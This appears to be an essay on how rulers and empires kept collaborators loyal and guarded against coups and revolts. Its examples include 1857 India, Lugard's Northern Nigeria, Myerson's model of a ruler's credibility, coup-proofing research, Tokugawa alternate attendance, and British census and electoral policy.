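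The revolt of 1857 showed how valuable collaborators were to British rule. A year earlier the East India Company had annexed the kingdom of Awadh, though its kings had been allies for generations, and had then taken villages away from many of its great landlords. Awadh became a centre of the revolt, and many of those landlords joined it. Most zamindars in Bengal and most of the larger princes did not. The Company's treatment of these groups may not fully explain the difference, because the revolt began among its Indian soldiers, and a large share of them came from Awadh. But the British concluded that they needed to keep their allies. They returned estates to the landlords, stopped annexing states and promised to honour the princes' treaties. They also changed which peoples they recruited into the army.

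British officials in nineteenth-century India also used force to back their bargains. The London Review of Books quotes the historian D. A. Washbrook on how they spread garrisons across the country, sent soldiers to attend tax collection and treated the slightest disorder as the start of a revolt. A zamindar who turned disloyal risked facing those garrisons.

Mohandas Gandhi, who led India's independence movement, reasoned much as la Boétie had. In *Hind Swaraj* (1909) he wrote that the English had not taken India, but that Indians had given it to them. From 1920 he asked Indians to return their titles and withdraw from British courts, schools and councils. These campaigns grew over the next decade. *Myths of continuity and European exceptionalism* describes the pledge read at meetings across the country in 1930, which for the first time demanded complete independence instead of home rule.

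Yet most of the officials stayed in their posts. By 1947 more than half of the Civil Service's 980 or so members were Indian, and they continued to run the districts until the British left. Many could see that they would soon work for the government that replaced the British. So the British still had collaborators, but had run out of ones who expected British rule to last. After the Second World War, they also lacked the money and troops to hold the country without such people.

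### Lugard and the emirs

Britain declared a protectorate over Northern Nigeria in 1900 and put Frederick Lugard, a soldier, in charge of it. He had about 3,000 African troops under British officers for a population that officials later put at around nine million. Most of the region belonged to the Sokoto Caliphate, a federation of Muslim emirates that already had courts, district heads and a tax system.

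In 1903, after his troops had taken Kano and Sokoto, Lugard announced that the right to appoint the sultan and the emirs, and to levy taxes, had passed to the British. He promised not to interfere with Islam. He replaced emirs who had resisted, usually with their relatives, and left the emirates' governments in place under the supervision of a British resident. The emirs' officials collected the taxes, kept an agreed share and passed on the rest. Historians use the term indirect rule for imperial government through existing or appointed local authorities. Lugard later turned it into a doctrine for other colonies.

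The first serious test came in February 1906, when followers of a religious leader at Satiru, a village near Sokoto, wiped out much of a small British column. Most of Lugard's troops were far away on another campaign. If the emirs had risen, he might have lost the north, but the sultan and the neighbouring emirs stayed loyal and sent men. The British and their allies then destroyed the village and killed perhaps 2,000 people.

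The emirs had good reason to fear the revolt at Satiru. Most were Fulani, and their ancestors had conquered the mainly Hausa population in a holy war a century earlier. A successful peasant revolt under a new holy man might have removed them as well as Lugard. If so, they would not have gained by joining the rebels, and Lugard was exploiting an old conflict of interest more than dividing natural allies.

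In *The politics of collaboration*, the historian Beach argues that collaborators in southern Mashonaland, in what is now Zimbabwe, kept the Victoria District safe for the settlers during the risings of 1896–7. Beach traces their choices to events of the previous century as well as to the six years since the settlers arrived.

Indirect rule worked much worse where there was nobody like an emir. Many Igbo communities in south-eastern Nigeria had no chiefs and made decisions through councils, age groups and women's associations. The British gave selected men warrants and called them chiefs. These men could keep the first of Robinson's bargains but had little to offer under the second, and many enriched themselves through the courts they ran. In late 1929 a rumour spread that the government would tax women. Tens of thousands of women, organised through networks that officials had hardly noticed,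 surrounded the warrant chiefs' homes, demanded their resignation and attacked the courts. Troops and police killed more than fifty of the women, and the government later abandoned the warrant chief system.

In the late 1930s, Nigeria still had fewer than 400 British administrators for about 20 million people. When colonial governments hired more officials and pushed the chiefs aside, they lost touch with their subjects, which Bührer and colleagues count among the main causes of decolonisation.

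### Parties and parliaments

Modern autocrats may need collaborators even when they govern their own people. In what political scientists call co-option, an autocrat can appoint a possible opponent to a parliament, or give a union leader a seat in the ruling party, so that they lose something if the regime falls.

In *Authoritarian Institutions and the Survival of Autocrats* (2007), the political scientists Jennifer Gandhi and Adam Przeworski studied all authoritarian rulers in power between 1946 and 1996. They argue that a legislature with parties gives outsiders a stake in the ruler's survival, and that rulers use one when they need cooperation or fear rebellion. Rulers who had such legislatures tended to last longer.

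Unions loyal to Mexico's Institutional Revolutionary Party, which governed until 2000, received health care, subsidised housing and pensions that the rest of the population could not get, according to The Loop's *Political institutions in authoritarian regimes may look democratic*. Union members who wanted a different government therefore had to weigh the risk of losing these benefits.

In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik explains that a party binds people better than a simple bribe does because it makes members serve first and rewards them later. Suppose a member does ten years of dull work that leaves him worse off by 1 a year, then holds a post worth 3 a year for twenty years. His net gain over his career is 50. If the party spread that gain evenly over the thirty years, he would have about 33 still to come after the first ten. Because the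 party makes him wait, he has 60 still to come, nearly twice as much, and he loses all of it if the regime falls.

Dictatorships with strong parties tend to last longer. The political scientist Barbara Geddes found in 1999 that single-party regimes since the Second World War had lasted about 23 years on average, compared with 15 for regimes built around one man and 9 for military ones. Ezrow and Frantz (2011) add in *State Institutions and the Survival of Dictatorships* that regimes with parties and legislatures are more likely to survive a change of leader.

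These figures don't show what causes what. A ruler who already feels secure may allow a parliament because it can't hurt him, while a weak ruler may open one in desperation. Parties and legislatures may also have different effects. *Authoritarian institutions and regime survival*, which covers 108 countries, finds that legislatures make dictators more stable, while parties can make them less so. Party members have less to fear from a transition to democracy because their party can protect their interests afterwards.

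Meng argues in *Accessing the State* that institutions restrain a dictator only if they give other members of the elite access to the state, and thus the means to challenge him. Guinea and Tanzania both had a socialist ruling party after independence. Tanzania also adopted term limits and succession rules, and its party still governs. In Guinea, the army took over within days of President Sékou Touré's death in 1984 and dissolved the party.

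### When to believe the ruler

The party member who has worked for ten years faces the same danger as la Boétie's favourites, because the ruler may never pay him. Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, worked out when a ruler's promise to pay is believable. He imagines an island whose ruler must defeat a challenger from time to time with the help of his captains. The captains fight now and are paid later, if they win. Between battles the ruler can govern without them, so he is tempted to keep their pay.

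In Myerson's numerical example, the island yields 90 a year and challengers arrive about once every five years. People discount future income at 5 percent a year. Fighting costs a captain 5. If each side has 30 captains, either is equally likely to win, and a captain needs to expect 2.5 a year to make fighting worthwhile. The ruler therefore pays out 75 and keeps 15. Taking account of the battles he may lose, his position is worth

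15/(0.05 + 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.5) = 100

If he pays nobody, he keeps the whole 90 until the next challenger removes him, which is worth 90/(0.05 + 0.2), or 360. The captains' threat to desert him at the next battle is too weak to make him pay, and captains who understand this won't fight for him in the first place. If they could depose him as soon as he broke his word, cheating would be worth nothing, and he would pay.

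The ruler is even less trustworthy if the captains can't talk to each other. Suppose he secretly stops paying one of the 30. That captain deserts, the others don't find out, and the value of the ruler's position rises to about 115. Cheating a second captain would raise it again. Each captain can see that he might be next, or that others might already have deserted and left the army smaller than the ruler claims.

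| What the captains can do if he cheats one of them | Largest rival force against which he can recruit anyone |
|---|---|
| Only the cheated captain finds out and leaves | 12 |
| All find out and desert him at the next challenge | 16 |
| All find out and can depose him at once | 38 |

In this example, rulers whose captains can depose them end up with 30 captains each. A ruler whose captains can't depose him would have to fight alone against rivals of that size. Before taking power, he therefore does better to set up what Myerson calls a court, where his supporters meet regularly and would notice if one of them stopped coming. The court must also watch whom he recruits, because a ruler who can freely replace old supporters has no reason to pay them.

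The protection does not cover people the courtiers regard as aliens, because the ruler can cheat such people without losing the courtiers' trust. The Indian princes were in roughly this position. From 1921 they could complain together in a Chamber of Princes, but they could not remove a British government, and British voters did not see the princes' treaties as promises to themselves. In 1947 Britain let the treaties lapse and left the princes to make what terms they could with India and Pakistan.

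Like a new ruler, a rebel leader offers his followers mostly promises, so he needs them to trust him. Myerson suggests that a secret organisation such as al-Qaeda may need a secure base where its members can meet their leaders and build that trust. A ruler who keeps rebels from gathering therefore stops them from agreeing on a date to act and also makes it harder for them to trust their leader.

### The supporters he can't afford to divide

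Myerson's result supports dividing a ruler's subjects and enemies but not his own captains, because a ruler who keeps his captains apart can't make them believe him.

Stalin is an obvious counterexample. According to Nikita Khrushchev's 1956 speech, the secret police arrested and shot 98 of the 139 members and candidates elected to the Central Committee at the 1934 Communist Party congress. Stalin still held power when he died in 1953. Myerson accepts that an established tyrant can trap his supporters by making them suspect one another, but he replies that nobody would have helped such a man to power if they had known what he would do, so his early supporters must have misjudged him.

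This comes close to saving the theory by calling its hardest cases mistakes. But the timing fits. In the 1920s, when Stalin still had rivals, he won followers by reliably giving them posts, and he killed them after the rivals were gone. That he survived the German invasion in 1941 fits less well, because the theory implies that such a regime is weak when an outside challenger arrives. However, the captains in Myerson's model can stay home without being punished, whereas a Soviet officer who did so could expect his own side to shoot him and had seen how badly the Germans treated prisoners.

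The result depends on the ruler's needing voluntary effort. Threats may be enough to make a clerk copy documents, but they work badly on a general who must take risks out of the ruler's sight. (A ruler who could replace such people with machines would have fewer promises to keep.)

The court that makes a ruler believable can also overthrow him. Svolik counted 303 dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders removed 205 of them in coups, and popular uprisings removed only 32. A ruler strong enough to do without his allies therefore has good reason to close the court. Boix and Svolik (2009) find that institutions help a regime survive only while the allies could credibly rebel, and that rulers abandon these institutions once power shifts far enough in their favour.

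Stalin's successors gave the party elite secure jobs and privileges, and restored regular meetings where its members discussed how the leader was behaving. In October 1964 members of this elite called Khrushchev back from his holiday, told him at a meeting that he was retiring, and gave him a pension.

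## Keeping officials, nobles and soldiers from combining

The men who removed Khrushchev from power needed only the head of the secret police, the defence minister and enough votes at one meeting. People who serve a ruler already have offices, soldiers and access to him, so a handful of them can do what might otherwise take thousands of rebels. The ruler can make it harder for them to plot, but he can't simply keep them apart, because supporters who never meet have little reason to believe his promises.

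Plotters need time to work out whom they can trust. They must also keep the plot secret from the ruler, accept the danger to their families, and get past his guards when they act. Rulers have made each of these harder by rotating officials between posts, giving several offices the same duties, holding relatives hostage or making nobles live at court, and keeping a second army to block the first.

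### Moving people before they trust one another

Suppose a plot needs five particular officials, who must work together for two years before they trust one another enough to act. If each has a 5 percent chance of losing his post in any year, the chance that all five are still in place after two years is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 0.60. The ruler can reduce that to about 0.03, without knowing who the plotters are, by raising each official's yearly chance of losing his post to 30 percent.

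Mobutu kept officials in Zaire from combining against him by frequently removing and reshuffling them. Acemoglu and colleagues quote historians who counted 212 leaders in his first decade. Twenty-nine of them went straight from office to prison, and he removed another 26 for disloyalty or dishonesty. He reshuffled the ruling party's Political Bureau a dozen times, and only six people appeared on at least half of its membership lists.

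Officials whom Mobutu dismissed could hope to return to office. Nguza Karl-i-Bond was foreign minister before a court sentenced him to death for treason in 1977. Mobutu later released him and made him prime minister. By 1981 he was in exile, where he wrote a book about the regime, and a few years later he was Mobutu's ambassador to the United States. A disgraced minister who might get his job back has a reason not to join rebels, and each dismissal also gives hope to people waiting for a post.

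In the Dominican Republic, Trujillo made members of congress sign resignations when they took office. Some reportedly received theirs in the middle of a speech. Between 1942 and 1947, the 42-seat lower house had 139 resignations, more than three for every seat, and the 19-seat Senate had 32. He also kept signed, undated resignations for other government employees, some of whom learned that they had resigned when they arrived at work.

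Acemoglu and colleagues use Mobutu and Trujillo to illustrate their bribery model, in which the ruler never has to carry out his threats. But both men carried out their threats constantly, and more often against individuals than against whole groups.

An official who expects to be gone in two years learns little about his work and has good reason to steal quickly. In 1992, income per person in Zaire was less than half what it was in 1960, though Mobutu's own theft and his seizure of foreign firms probably did more damage than his reshuffling of officials. The Dominican economy seems to have grown under Trujillo despite the confusion in his government. Imperial China also moved its magistrates every few years and barred them from serving in their home provinces. It kept running partly because local clerks stayed in place, but this gave the clerks much of the power.

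### Giving two offices the same job

A ruler who relies on one secret police force to watch the army may hear nothing about a plot if the force's chief joins it. If two forces watch the army and each other, the plotters need to win over both chiefs. Each chief also has a reason to report the plot first, because he will get the credit and his rival will look like an accomplice. This only works if each chief can report directly to the ruler and can't block the other's reports.

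The political scientist Sheena Chestnut Greitens argues in *Dictators and Their Secret Police* (2016) that dividing the police into rival agencies leads to more violence. A dictator who mainly fears his own elite tends to split his security forces and recruit them from a narrow group he trusts. The agencies keep information from one another, and their officers know few people outside that group. Officers who can't tell which villager is working with the rebels are more likely to arrest or kill many villagers. Each agency may also use violence to show the ruler that it is more zealous than its rivals. A dictator who mainly fears a popular revolt does better with one force that recruits widely.

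Greitens mainly follows Taiwan, the Philippines and South Korea over time. In Taiwan, violence was high around 1950, when several agencies competed, and it fell after Chiang Kai-shek brought them under common control. In the Philippines, Ferdinand Marcos increasingly divided his security forces, and violence rose. But the communist threat also changed. Chiang's police had already broken much of the communist underground in Taiwan, while the communist insurgency in the Philippines was growing. Her detailed evidence on how the agencies worked makes the argument more convincing than the timing alone would, but three countries are a small sample.

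### Hostages in Edo

The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled Japan from 1603 to 1868, had to control some 260 lords with their own lands, castles and samurai. From 1635 the shogun Iemitsu required lords to spend alternate years in his capital, Edo, now Tokyo. The rule first applied to lords outside the Tokugawa family's own following, but he soon extended it to most of the others. The lords' wives and heirs had to live in Edo permanently. Guards on the main roads looked for guns going into the city and women leaving it. Historians call this system alternate attendance.

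Unlike the penalty for lone revolt in the example of the hills and the coast, a hostage can deter a lord who is certain that all the others will rise. The shogun could kill the lord's heir on the first day of a revolt, even if the revolt later succeeded, so the lord stays loyal if he would lose more by his heir's death than he would gain from a joint revolt. A hostage therefore has the same effect on the confidence threshold as a yearly payment for staying quiet, but the shogun doesn't have to pay the lord.

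The lords paid for their journeys to Edo and their mansions there themselves. The lord of Kaga, one of the richest, sometimes travelled with more than 2,000 people. The journeys often took between 5 and 20 percent of a domain's spending, and the mansions cost much more. Together they could use up half or more of a domain's cash income. This left the lords with less money for soldiers and weapons, and many went into debt to merchants.

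Gathering the lords in Edo made them easier for the shogun to watch, even though it put possible rebels in one city. He also banned lords' families from intermarrying without his permission. At any time about half the lords were away from their own lands and troops, so a league of neighbouring lords would probably have had some of its leaders within his reach.

No league of lords seriously threatened the Tokugawa for more than two centuries. Alternate attendance was not the only reason, because the Tokugawa also held far more land than any other family and could move a lord to another domain or abolish his domain.

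The system weakened when Japan needed the lords' money for coastal defences, after American warships forced the country to open its ports in the 1850s. In 1862 the shogunate cut the lords' stays in Edo to about a hundred days every three years and let their families go home. It tried to restore the old rules two years later, but many lords ignored the order. In 1866 the domains of Satsuma and Chōshū, which had recently been bitter enemies, made a secret alliance, and in 1868 they led the overthrow of the shogunate. The shogunate was already weak when it relaxed the rules, so relaxing them may have been as much a symptom of its decline as a cause.

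### Rebuilding the Indian army

In the revolt of 1857, about 40,000 regular Indian soldiers of the Bengal Army mutinied, and the British disarmed or disbanded some 27,000 more. Only about 6,000 remained loyal and under arms. A royal commission led by Jonathan Peel, the secretary of state for war, reported in March 1859 on how to rebuild the forces.

The Spectator's *The Indian Army Report* summarised the Peel Commission's advice that May. The Commission wanted 80,000 European troops in India, with 50,000 in Bengal and 15,000 each in Madras and Bombay, which had separate armies. It recommended at most two Indian soldiers for each European in Bengal, and three in Madras and Bombay. These ratios allow up to 190,000 Indian soldiers (100,000 in Bengal and 45,000 each in Madras and Bombay), the number a speaker gave to the House of Commons that July, according to UK Parliament. The Commission also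 wanted Europeans to control most of the artillery.

The Commission's witnesses disagreed about how to organise the Indian soldiers. Lord Elphinstone, the governor of Bombay, wanted to keep different peoples in separate regiments. Stewart (1947), in *Imperialism and the Indian Army*, quotes his advice: "'Divide et impera' was the old Roman motto and it should be ours." Elphinstone compared the army to an iron steamship, which is safer if its builders divide it into compartments. If every regiment mixed all the peoples of India, he feared, a grievance they shared could spread through the whole army. (Stewart dates this minute to May 1859, but it describes the mutiny as having happened "last year", so 1858 is more likely.)

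Stewart, who was attacking British rule a few months before it ended, chose his quotations to show that the British lived by this maxim. But some of the people he quoted were describing something they had observed. The Muslim writer Syed Ahmed Khan, who had sided with the British, thought that Hindus and Muslims in the same Bengal regiments had come to see themselves as one body, and that when some of them did something, the rest joined in. A committee of British officials in the Punjab also noticed that soldiers who served together lost their prejudices. The committee considered this dangerous and proposed recruiting each regiment from one province, so that Muslims from different regions would go on disliking one another.

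The Peel Commission advised mixing nationalities and castes within each regiment, the opposite of what Elphinstone wanted. The Spectator welcomed this as the system already in use in Bombay. Most of the Bombay Army had stayed loyal in 1857, which counted in favour of mixing.

Soldiers in a mixed regiment may find it harder to agree on a mutiny, but only while they remain strangers. Soldiers in a regiment drawn from one people can agree more easily, but the government can send another regiment to stop them. Supporters of either arrangement could cite what had happened in Bengal, where many regiments mixed Hindus and Muslims but recruited heavily from high-caste families in the same part of northern India.

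Over the following decades the British often combined the two systems. Stewart describes battalions with separate companies of Sikhs, Punjabi Muslims and Hindus, all under British officers. A second inquiry, in 1879, called for four separate army corps that could act as "checks each upon the other".

The British purpose is well documented, but the policy's effect is harder to measure. The Indian Army never again revolted on the scale of 1857, but after 1857 it also faced far more British troops, who had most of the artillery and could travel by railway. Stewart points out that the Royal Indian Navy didn't separate its sailors by religion, and that Hindus and Muslims mutinied together there in 1946. By then, however, the sailors could already see that the British were preparing to leave.

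### A second army near the palace

A ruler without foreign troops can keep several armed forces of his own under separate command, so that none can seize power unopposed. This is called counterbalancing. Quinlivan's *Coup-Proofing* (1999) examines how Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria did this and lists five elements of their defence against coups: giving critical posts to people with family, ethnic or religious ties to the ruler, creating a parallel army, having security agencies that watch the soldiers and one another, encouraging professional skill in the regular army, and paying for all of these measures.

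The parallel force only has to fight off the disloyal troops who can reach the palace quickly, not win a civil war against the regular army. It therefore needs to be near the capital, carry heavy weapons and take orders from the ruler through its own chain of command. In Saudi Arabia, the regular army had bases near the borders, while the National Guard, recruited from loyal tribes, had garrisons between the army and the capital. In Syria, the forces guarding Damascus got new T-72 tanks before the units facing Israel did.

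A ruler seldom has enough people he trusts to fill his whole army. Quinlivan calculates that a community with Iraq's age structure needs more than 70,000 people to supply 10,000 men aged 20 to 39, roughly one division, even if every man of that age serves. Saddam Hussein's tribe made up about 0.1 percent of Iraq's population, or some 22,000 people in the late 1990s, and could supply about 3,000 such men. To fight a foreign war, he had to arm many people outside his tribe, and he then needed a trusted force to guard against them.

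Quinlivan counts 55 coup attempts in Arab states between March 1949 and the end of 1980, about half of them successful. Syria alone had three successful coups in 1949. Hafez al-Asad took power there in 1970 and Saddam became president of Iraq in 1979, and both stayed in power for decades. But Quinlivan chose regimes that had survived, so his cases can't show how often similar precautions failed elsewhere.

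### Failed coups and new ones

The political scientist Erica De Bruin tested counterbalancing on a much larger sample. According to Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions* (2021), she used more than 2,200 sources to record the security forces of 110 countries over fifty years. In *Preventing Coups d’état* (2018), she found that coup attempts were less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalanced, but that these rulers didn't face fewer attempts. Creating a new security force was associated with higher odds of an attempt the following year.

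Having several forces could make it harder for their commanders to meet and plan a coup together. De Bruin examined sixteen coup attempts, twelve of which failed, to see whether this explained the failures. She found that this difficulty mattered less than some soldiers having a reason to resist. If the army takes power, it may disband the presidential guard or cut its pay. The army's leaders can promise not to, but the guard has little reason to believe them. This is the same commitment problem as the one between the hills and the coast, and here it protects the ruler.

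A new force can also anger the army before it is strong enough to stop a coup. Kwame Nkrumah of Ghana treated his presidential guard better than the regular army, and army officers resented the difference. When they launched a coup in February 1966, the guard fought back but lost. In Mali, Modibo Keïta's popular militia angered the army, which overthrew him in 1968.

The risk of a coup attempt may depend on the kind of force a ruler creates. According to *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*, The Strategy Bridge's review of De Bruin's 2020 book, new militias and intelligence services were associated with a higher risk of an attempt the next year. New presidential guards and militarised police forces had no statistically significant effect, although Nkrumah's guard shows that creating one can still go badly for an individual ruler.

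An invented example shows when creating a new guard might be worth the risk. Suppose a ruler faces a 5 percent chance of a coup attempt each year and half of attempts succeed, so his yearly risk of losing power to a coup is 2.5 percent. An established guard would cut the success rate to 25 percent and his yearly risk to 1.25 percent. But in the guard's first year, the chance of an attempt doubles to 10 percent and half still succeed, so his risk that year is 5 percent.

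| | Chance of an attempt | Chance it succeeds | Yearly risk of losing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 5% | 50% | 2.5% |
| New guard | 10% | 50% | 5% |
| Established guard | 5% | 25% | 1.25% |

The ruler's risk of a coup is 2.5 percentage points higher in the first year and 1.25 points lower in each later year, so the reductions offset the initial increase after about three years. A ruler who expects a coup soon is probably safer leaving the army as it is.

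The new guard may not be the cause of the higher risk in the first year, though. Rulers may create new forces because they already expect a coup, and De Bruin says that her data can't rule this out. Kyzym (2025), in *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups*, adds to this doubt by comparing how counterbalancing changed in autocracies after failed coups with how it changed in others over the same period. Dictators counterbalanced more after a failed coup, though the effect was moderate. One of Kyzym's examples is Turkey, where the government dismissed thousands of officers after the failed coup of July 2016 and moved the gendarmerie fully under the interior ministry. If rulers often build new forces just after a coup attempt, another attempt the next year may come from the same discontented officers.

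Researchers also disagree about how well coup-proofing protects rulers. Powell (2017) cites several studies that found it reduces coups, but Gutmann, in a review of De Bruin's book, doubts that counterbalancing does. *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, which covers the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013, finds that coups became rarer but that rulers still faced a high risk during their longer time in office. On that account, coup-proofing ends rapid series of coups like the one Syria once had and gives rulers more years in power, but it does not make them safe.

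The second force can also turn on the ruler. In *Why African Publics Turn to Military Coups*, Yekple and Mitkov (2026) count eleven coups in Africa between 2020 and 2025. In Niger and Gabon in 2023, the head of the presidential guard led the coup. Guard commanders have ambitions of their own, which is one reason a ruler might prefer automated forces.

Even when the second force stays loyal, it can turn a quick coup into a long war. Coup attempts rarely lead to civil war, but De Bruin finds that they are more likely to do so when the ruler has an armed counterweight. She compares two coups in the Dominican Republic, a bloodless one in 1963 and one in 1965 that grew into a civil war.

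Sudan's former president, Omar al-Bashir, built up the Rapid Support Forces, which grew out of militias in Darfur, partly as protection against his own army. In 2019 their commander joined the generals who removed al-Bashir. The army and the Rapid Support Forces then shared power uneasily until April 2023, when they went to war with each other.

### What the front line loses

A ruler who fears his army has reason to promote loyal officers over good ones. He may also ban large exercises, because they give troops practice in moving together that they could use to seize the palace. He might forbid commanders to talk to their neighbours or act without his approval. These measures make a coup harder, but they also weaken the army in modern battle, which requires units to coordinate quickly and commanders to use their own judgement.

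In *The Dictator's Army* (2015), the political scientist Caitlin Talmadge compared how the armies of North and South Vietnam, and of Iran and Iraq, fought in selected battles and how they handled promotions, training, command and information sharing. Armies organised to prevent coups fought worse, even when they had plenty of money and equipment. South Vietnam's 1st Division, whose officers had been freer to train and command it properly, fought better than most of the country's other units. This variation within one army makes it harder to attribute performance entirely to a country's wealth or culture.

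When Iraq went to war with Iran in 1980, its Republican Guard was little more than a brigade that protected the regime. Iraq's regular forces reached the Iranian city of Khorramshahr within days but couldn't take it. Saddam Hussein sent in the Guard, which helped win the city in October, but he kept part of the Guard back to protect Baghdad.

By 1986 the Guard had seven brigades, and Iran was winning important battles. In March 1987, according to Quinlivan, Saddam and his commanders met and considered the possibility of defeat. The Guard then grew to 28 brigades. Saddam could no longer fill it from his inner circle, so he transferred skilled officers from the regular army and drafted college students. In April 1988 Iraqi forces that included the Guard took less than two days to retake the Faw peninsula, which Iran had held for two years. Iraq also used poison gas there, and Iran was exhausted,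 so better training only partly explains the victory. Still, Talmadge finds that Iraq fought better where Saddam had relaxed his precautions.

The improved Guard was also more capable of a coup. At least one Guard division seems to have stayed around Baghdad throughout the 1991 ground war against the American-led coalition. Afterwards Saddam created the Special Republican Guard, whose duties included protecting him from the ordinary Republican Guard.

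Rulers face the same choice when they fight rebels. Powell argues that coup-proofing is most harmful when a ruler fears a coup too much to send his loyal troops away from the capital. If he feels safer, he can use them in the provinces, so the effect of coup-proofing on civil war should depend on how serious the coup threat is.

Mobutu kept his army weak because he couldn't be sure of its support, and he relied on foreign troops when he needed soldiers who could fight. French, Belgian and Moroccan forces helped him defeat invasions of his copper-mining province in 1977 and 1978. In October 1996, rebels backed by Rwanda attacked in the east, and this time France and Belgium didn't send troops. Many of his own soldiers looted the towns they were supposed to defend and fled. The rebels crossed the country and took the capital in May 1997.

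## Drawing and hardening lines between peoples

The British officers who argued after 1857 about mixing Sikhs, Hindus and Muslims assumed that these were the differences that mattered to an Indian soldier. But a Sikh soldier might also be a Punjabi, a farmer's son and a tenant in debt, and he shared each of these traits with different people. If an empire hands out land, seats and jobs by one label, people have good reason to organise around it and neglect the others.

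British administrators drew the border between Malawi and Zambia through the lands of the Chewa and the Tumbuka. The political scientist Daniel Posner surveyed villages a few miles apart on either side. In the Malawian villages, 61 percent of respondents said they wouldn't vote for a presidential candidate from the other group, compared with 21 percent in the Zambian ones. Each group's language and customs were the same on both sides of the border. But in Malawi each group is large enough to be the core of a national party, so they compete for power, whereas in Zambia both are small and are allies against larger groups from other regions.

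Nobody seems to have planned this rivalry, so it isn't divide and rule. But a ruler who understood how it worked could produce it on purpose.

### Moving whole peoples

The kings of Assyria, in what is now northern Iraq, moved conquered peoples around their empire for about three centuries. The historian Bustenay Oded counted 157 deportations in the surviving records and estimated that they displaced about 4.5 million people, though many of his figures come from kings' boasts. After the fall of Samaria, the capital of Israel, in about 720 BC, Sargon II claimed to have carried off 27,290 people. According to the Second Book of Kings, the Assyrians settled them in Mesopotamia and Media, and brought people from Babylon, Hamath and other cities to live in Samaria.

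Settlers like these held land that the king had given them and that their neighbours might want back. In the example of the hills and the coast, each people gains 6 from a joint revolt. But settlers who expect the locals to drive them out when the empire falls, at a loss of 3, have no reason to join a revolt even if they are certain it will succeed.

Preventing revolt was only one reason the Assyrians resettled people. They also wanted farmers for empty land, craftsmen for their cities and recruits for their army. They often kept families and even whole communities together, which probably made the settlers more productive but also left them among people they already trusted.

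The Incas may have resettled a quarter or more of their subjects in the century before the Spanish conquest. Pedro Cieza de León, a Spanish soldier who travelled through Peru in the 1540s, wrote that the settlers and the natives feared each other, and so both learned to obey. In the Cochabamba valley, in modern Bolivia, the emperor Huayna Capac removed most of the inhabitants and brought in some 14,000 workers from many peoples to grow maize for the state.

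Rome had stopped Macedonians from marrying or owning land across district borders. The Incas instead settled different peoples next to each other, but made sure that everyone could still tell them apart. Spanish chroniclers report that the Incas punished anyone who gave up the dress or headgear of his own people.

### Counting people in India

British officials first tried to count all of India's people in 1871–72, and from 1881 they held a census every ten years. They recorded religion and caste, though some people were hard to classify. In 1911 about 200,000 people in Gujarat described themselves as "Mohammedan Hindus", but the published tables had no category for mixed religion.

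Herbert Risley, who directed the census of 1901, had his officials rank the castes of each province by social standing. The ranking gave people who had never met a reason to organise. Caste associations collected evidence of noble origins and petitioned for a higher rank or a better name. The head of the 1911 census in Bengal reported that the petitions weighed about 120 pounds.

Totals by religion could have a similar effect. In 1909 U. N. Mukherji, a doctor in Calcutta, used census figures in a pamphlet called *Hindus: A Dying Race* to warn that Muslims were outgrowing Hindus in Bengal. A Hindu villager with Muslim neighbours had little reason to care how many Muslims lived 200 miles away until politicians began using the totals to claim jobs and seats.

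### Dividing Bengal

In 1903 the viceroy, Lord Curzon, proposed dividing the province of Bengal, which had about 78 million people under a single lieutenant-governor. Officials had complained for decades that it was too big. But Calcutta was also the centre of Indian nationalist politics, and Risley, by then the Government of India's home secretary, discussed this openly in internal notes. In February 1904 he wrote: "Bengal united is a power; Bengal divided will pull in several different ways." He considered this one of the merits of the plan. That December he wrote that a main object was "to split up and thereby weaken a solid body of opponents to our rule".

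The partition took effect in October 1905. The new eastern province had about 18 million Muslims and 12 million Hindus. In what remained of Bengal, Hindus were the majority, but speakers of Hindi and Oriya outnumbered Bengali speakers. The Bengali-speaking Hindus who led the opposition were therefore a minority in both provinces, by religion in the east and by language in the west. Curzon had already toured the east and told Muslims there that they would have a unity they hadn't known since they had their own rulers.

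At first the plan did the opposite of what Risley wanted. Nationalists held huge protests and organised a boycott of British goods, which spread well beyond Bengal. In 1911 the government announced that it would reunite the Bengali-speaking districts.

But the boycott also set some Bengalis against each other. Many activists in the east were Hindu landlords or their agents, and many of the people they told to buy more expensive Indian cloth were poor Muslim tenants. Riots broke out in several eastern districts in 1906 and 1907. The new province lasted only six years, but by its end people on both sides had a new grievance. Muslims who had expected jobs and schools from it felt betrayed when the government reversed the partition.

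### Separate voters

In 1909 the British enlarged India's legislative councils, which had little power, and gave Muslims separate electorates. Only Muslims could vote for the seats reserved for Muslims.

Suppose a town has 600 Hindu voters and 400 Muslim voters, and two Hindus are competing for one seat. The first candidate leads among Hindus by 350 votes to 250. If everyone votes together, the second can still win, 501 to 499, by getting 251 of the Muslim votes. Both candidates therefore have reason to find out what Muslims want. If Muslims vote separately for a seat of their own, the second candidate loses 350 to 250 whatever Muslims think of him. His best hope is to persuade more Hindus that he will defend them better than his rival.

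Muslim politicians had a serious argument for separate electorates. If people voted along religious lines in a joint election, 400 Muslims could lose every contest to 600 Hindus, and few Muslims had won seats under the old rules. Reserving seats for Muslims in a joint election would have guaranteed them some members, but the Hindu majority could have chosen which Muslims filled those seats. Separate electorates solved this problem, but left politicians with little to gain by appealing to voters of the other religion.

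### The bargain at Lucknow

Politicians from the two sides could still make deals before or after the election. In December 1916, the Muslim League and the main nationalist party, the Indian National Congress, met in Lucknow and agreed on a joint demand for more self-government. Congress accepted separate electorates, and in return the League accepted fixed shares of the elected Indian seats in each province.

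| Province | Muslim share of population, approximate | Muslim share of elected Indian seats |
|---|---|---|
| Punjab | 55% | 50% |
| Bengal | 53% | 40% |
| Bombay | 20% | 33% |
| United Provinces | 14% | 30% |
| Bihar and Orissa | 11% | 25% |
| Madras | 7% | 15% |
| Central Provinces | 4% | 15% |

Muslims would also have a third of the elected Indian seats in the central council. No council could pass a measure affecting either community if three quarters of that community's members on the council opposed it. The agreement shows that separate electorates didn't make cooperation impossible. Within a few years Gandhi was leading Hindus and Muslims in a joint campaign for self-government and for the protection of the Ottoman sultan's position as caliph, or head of the Muslim world.

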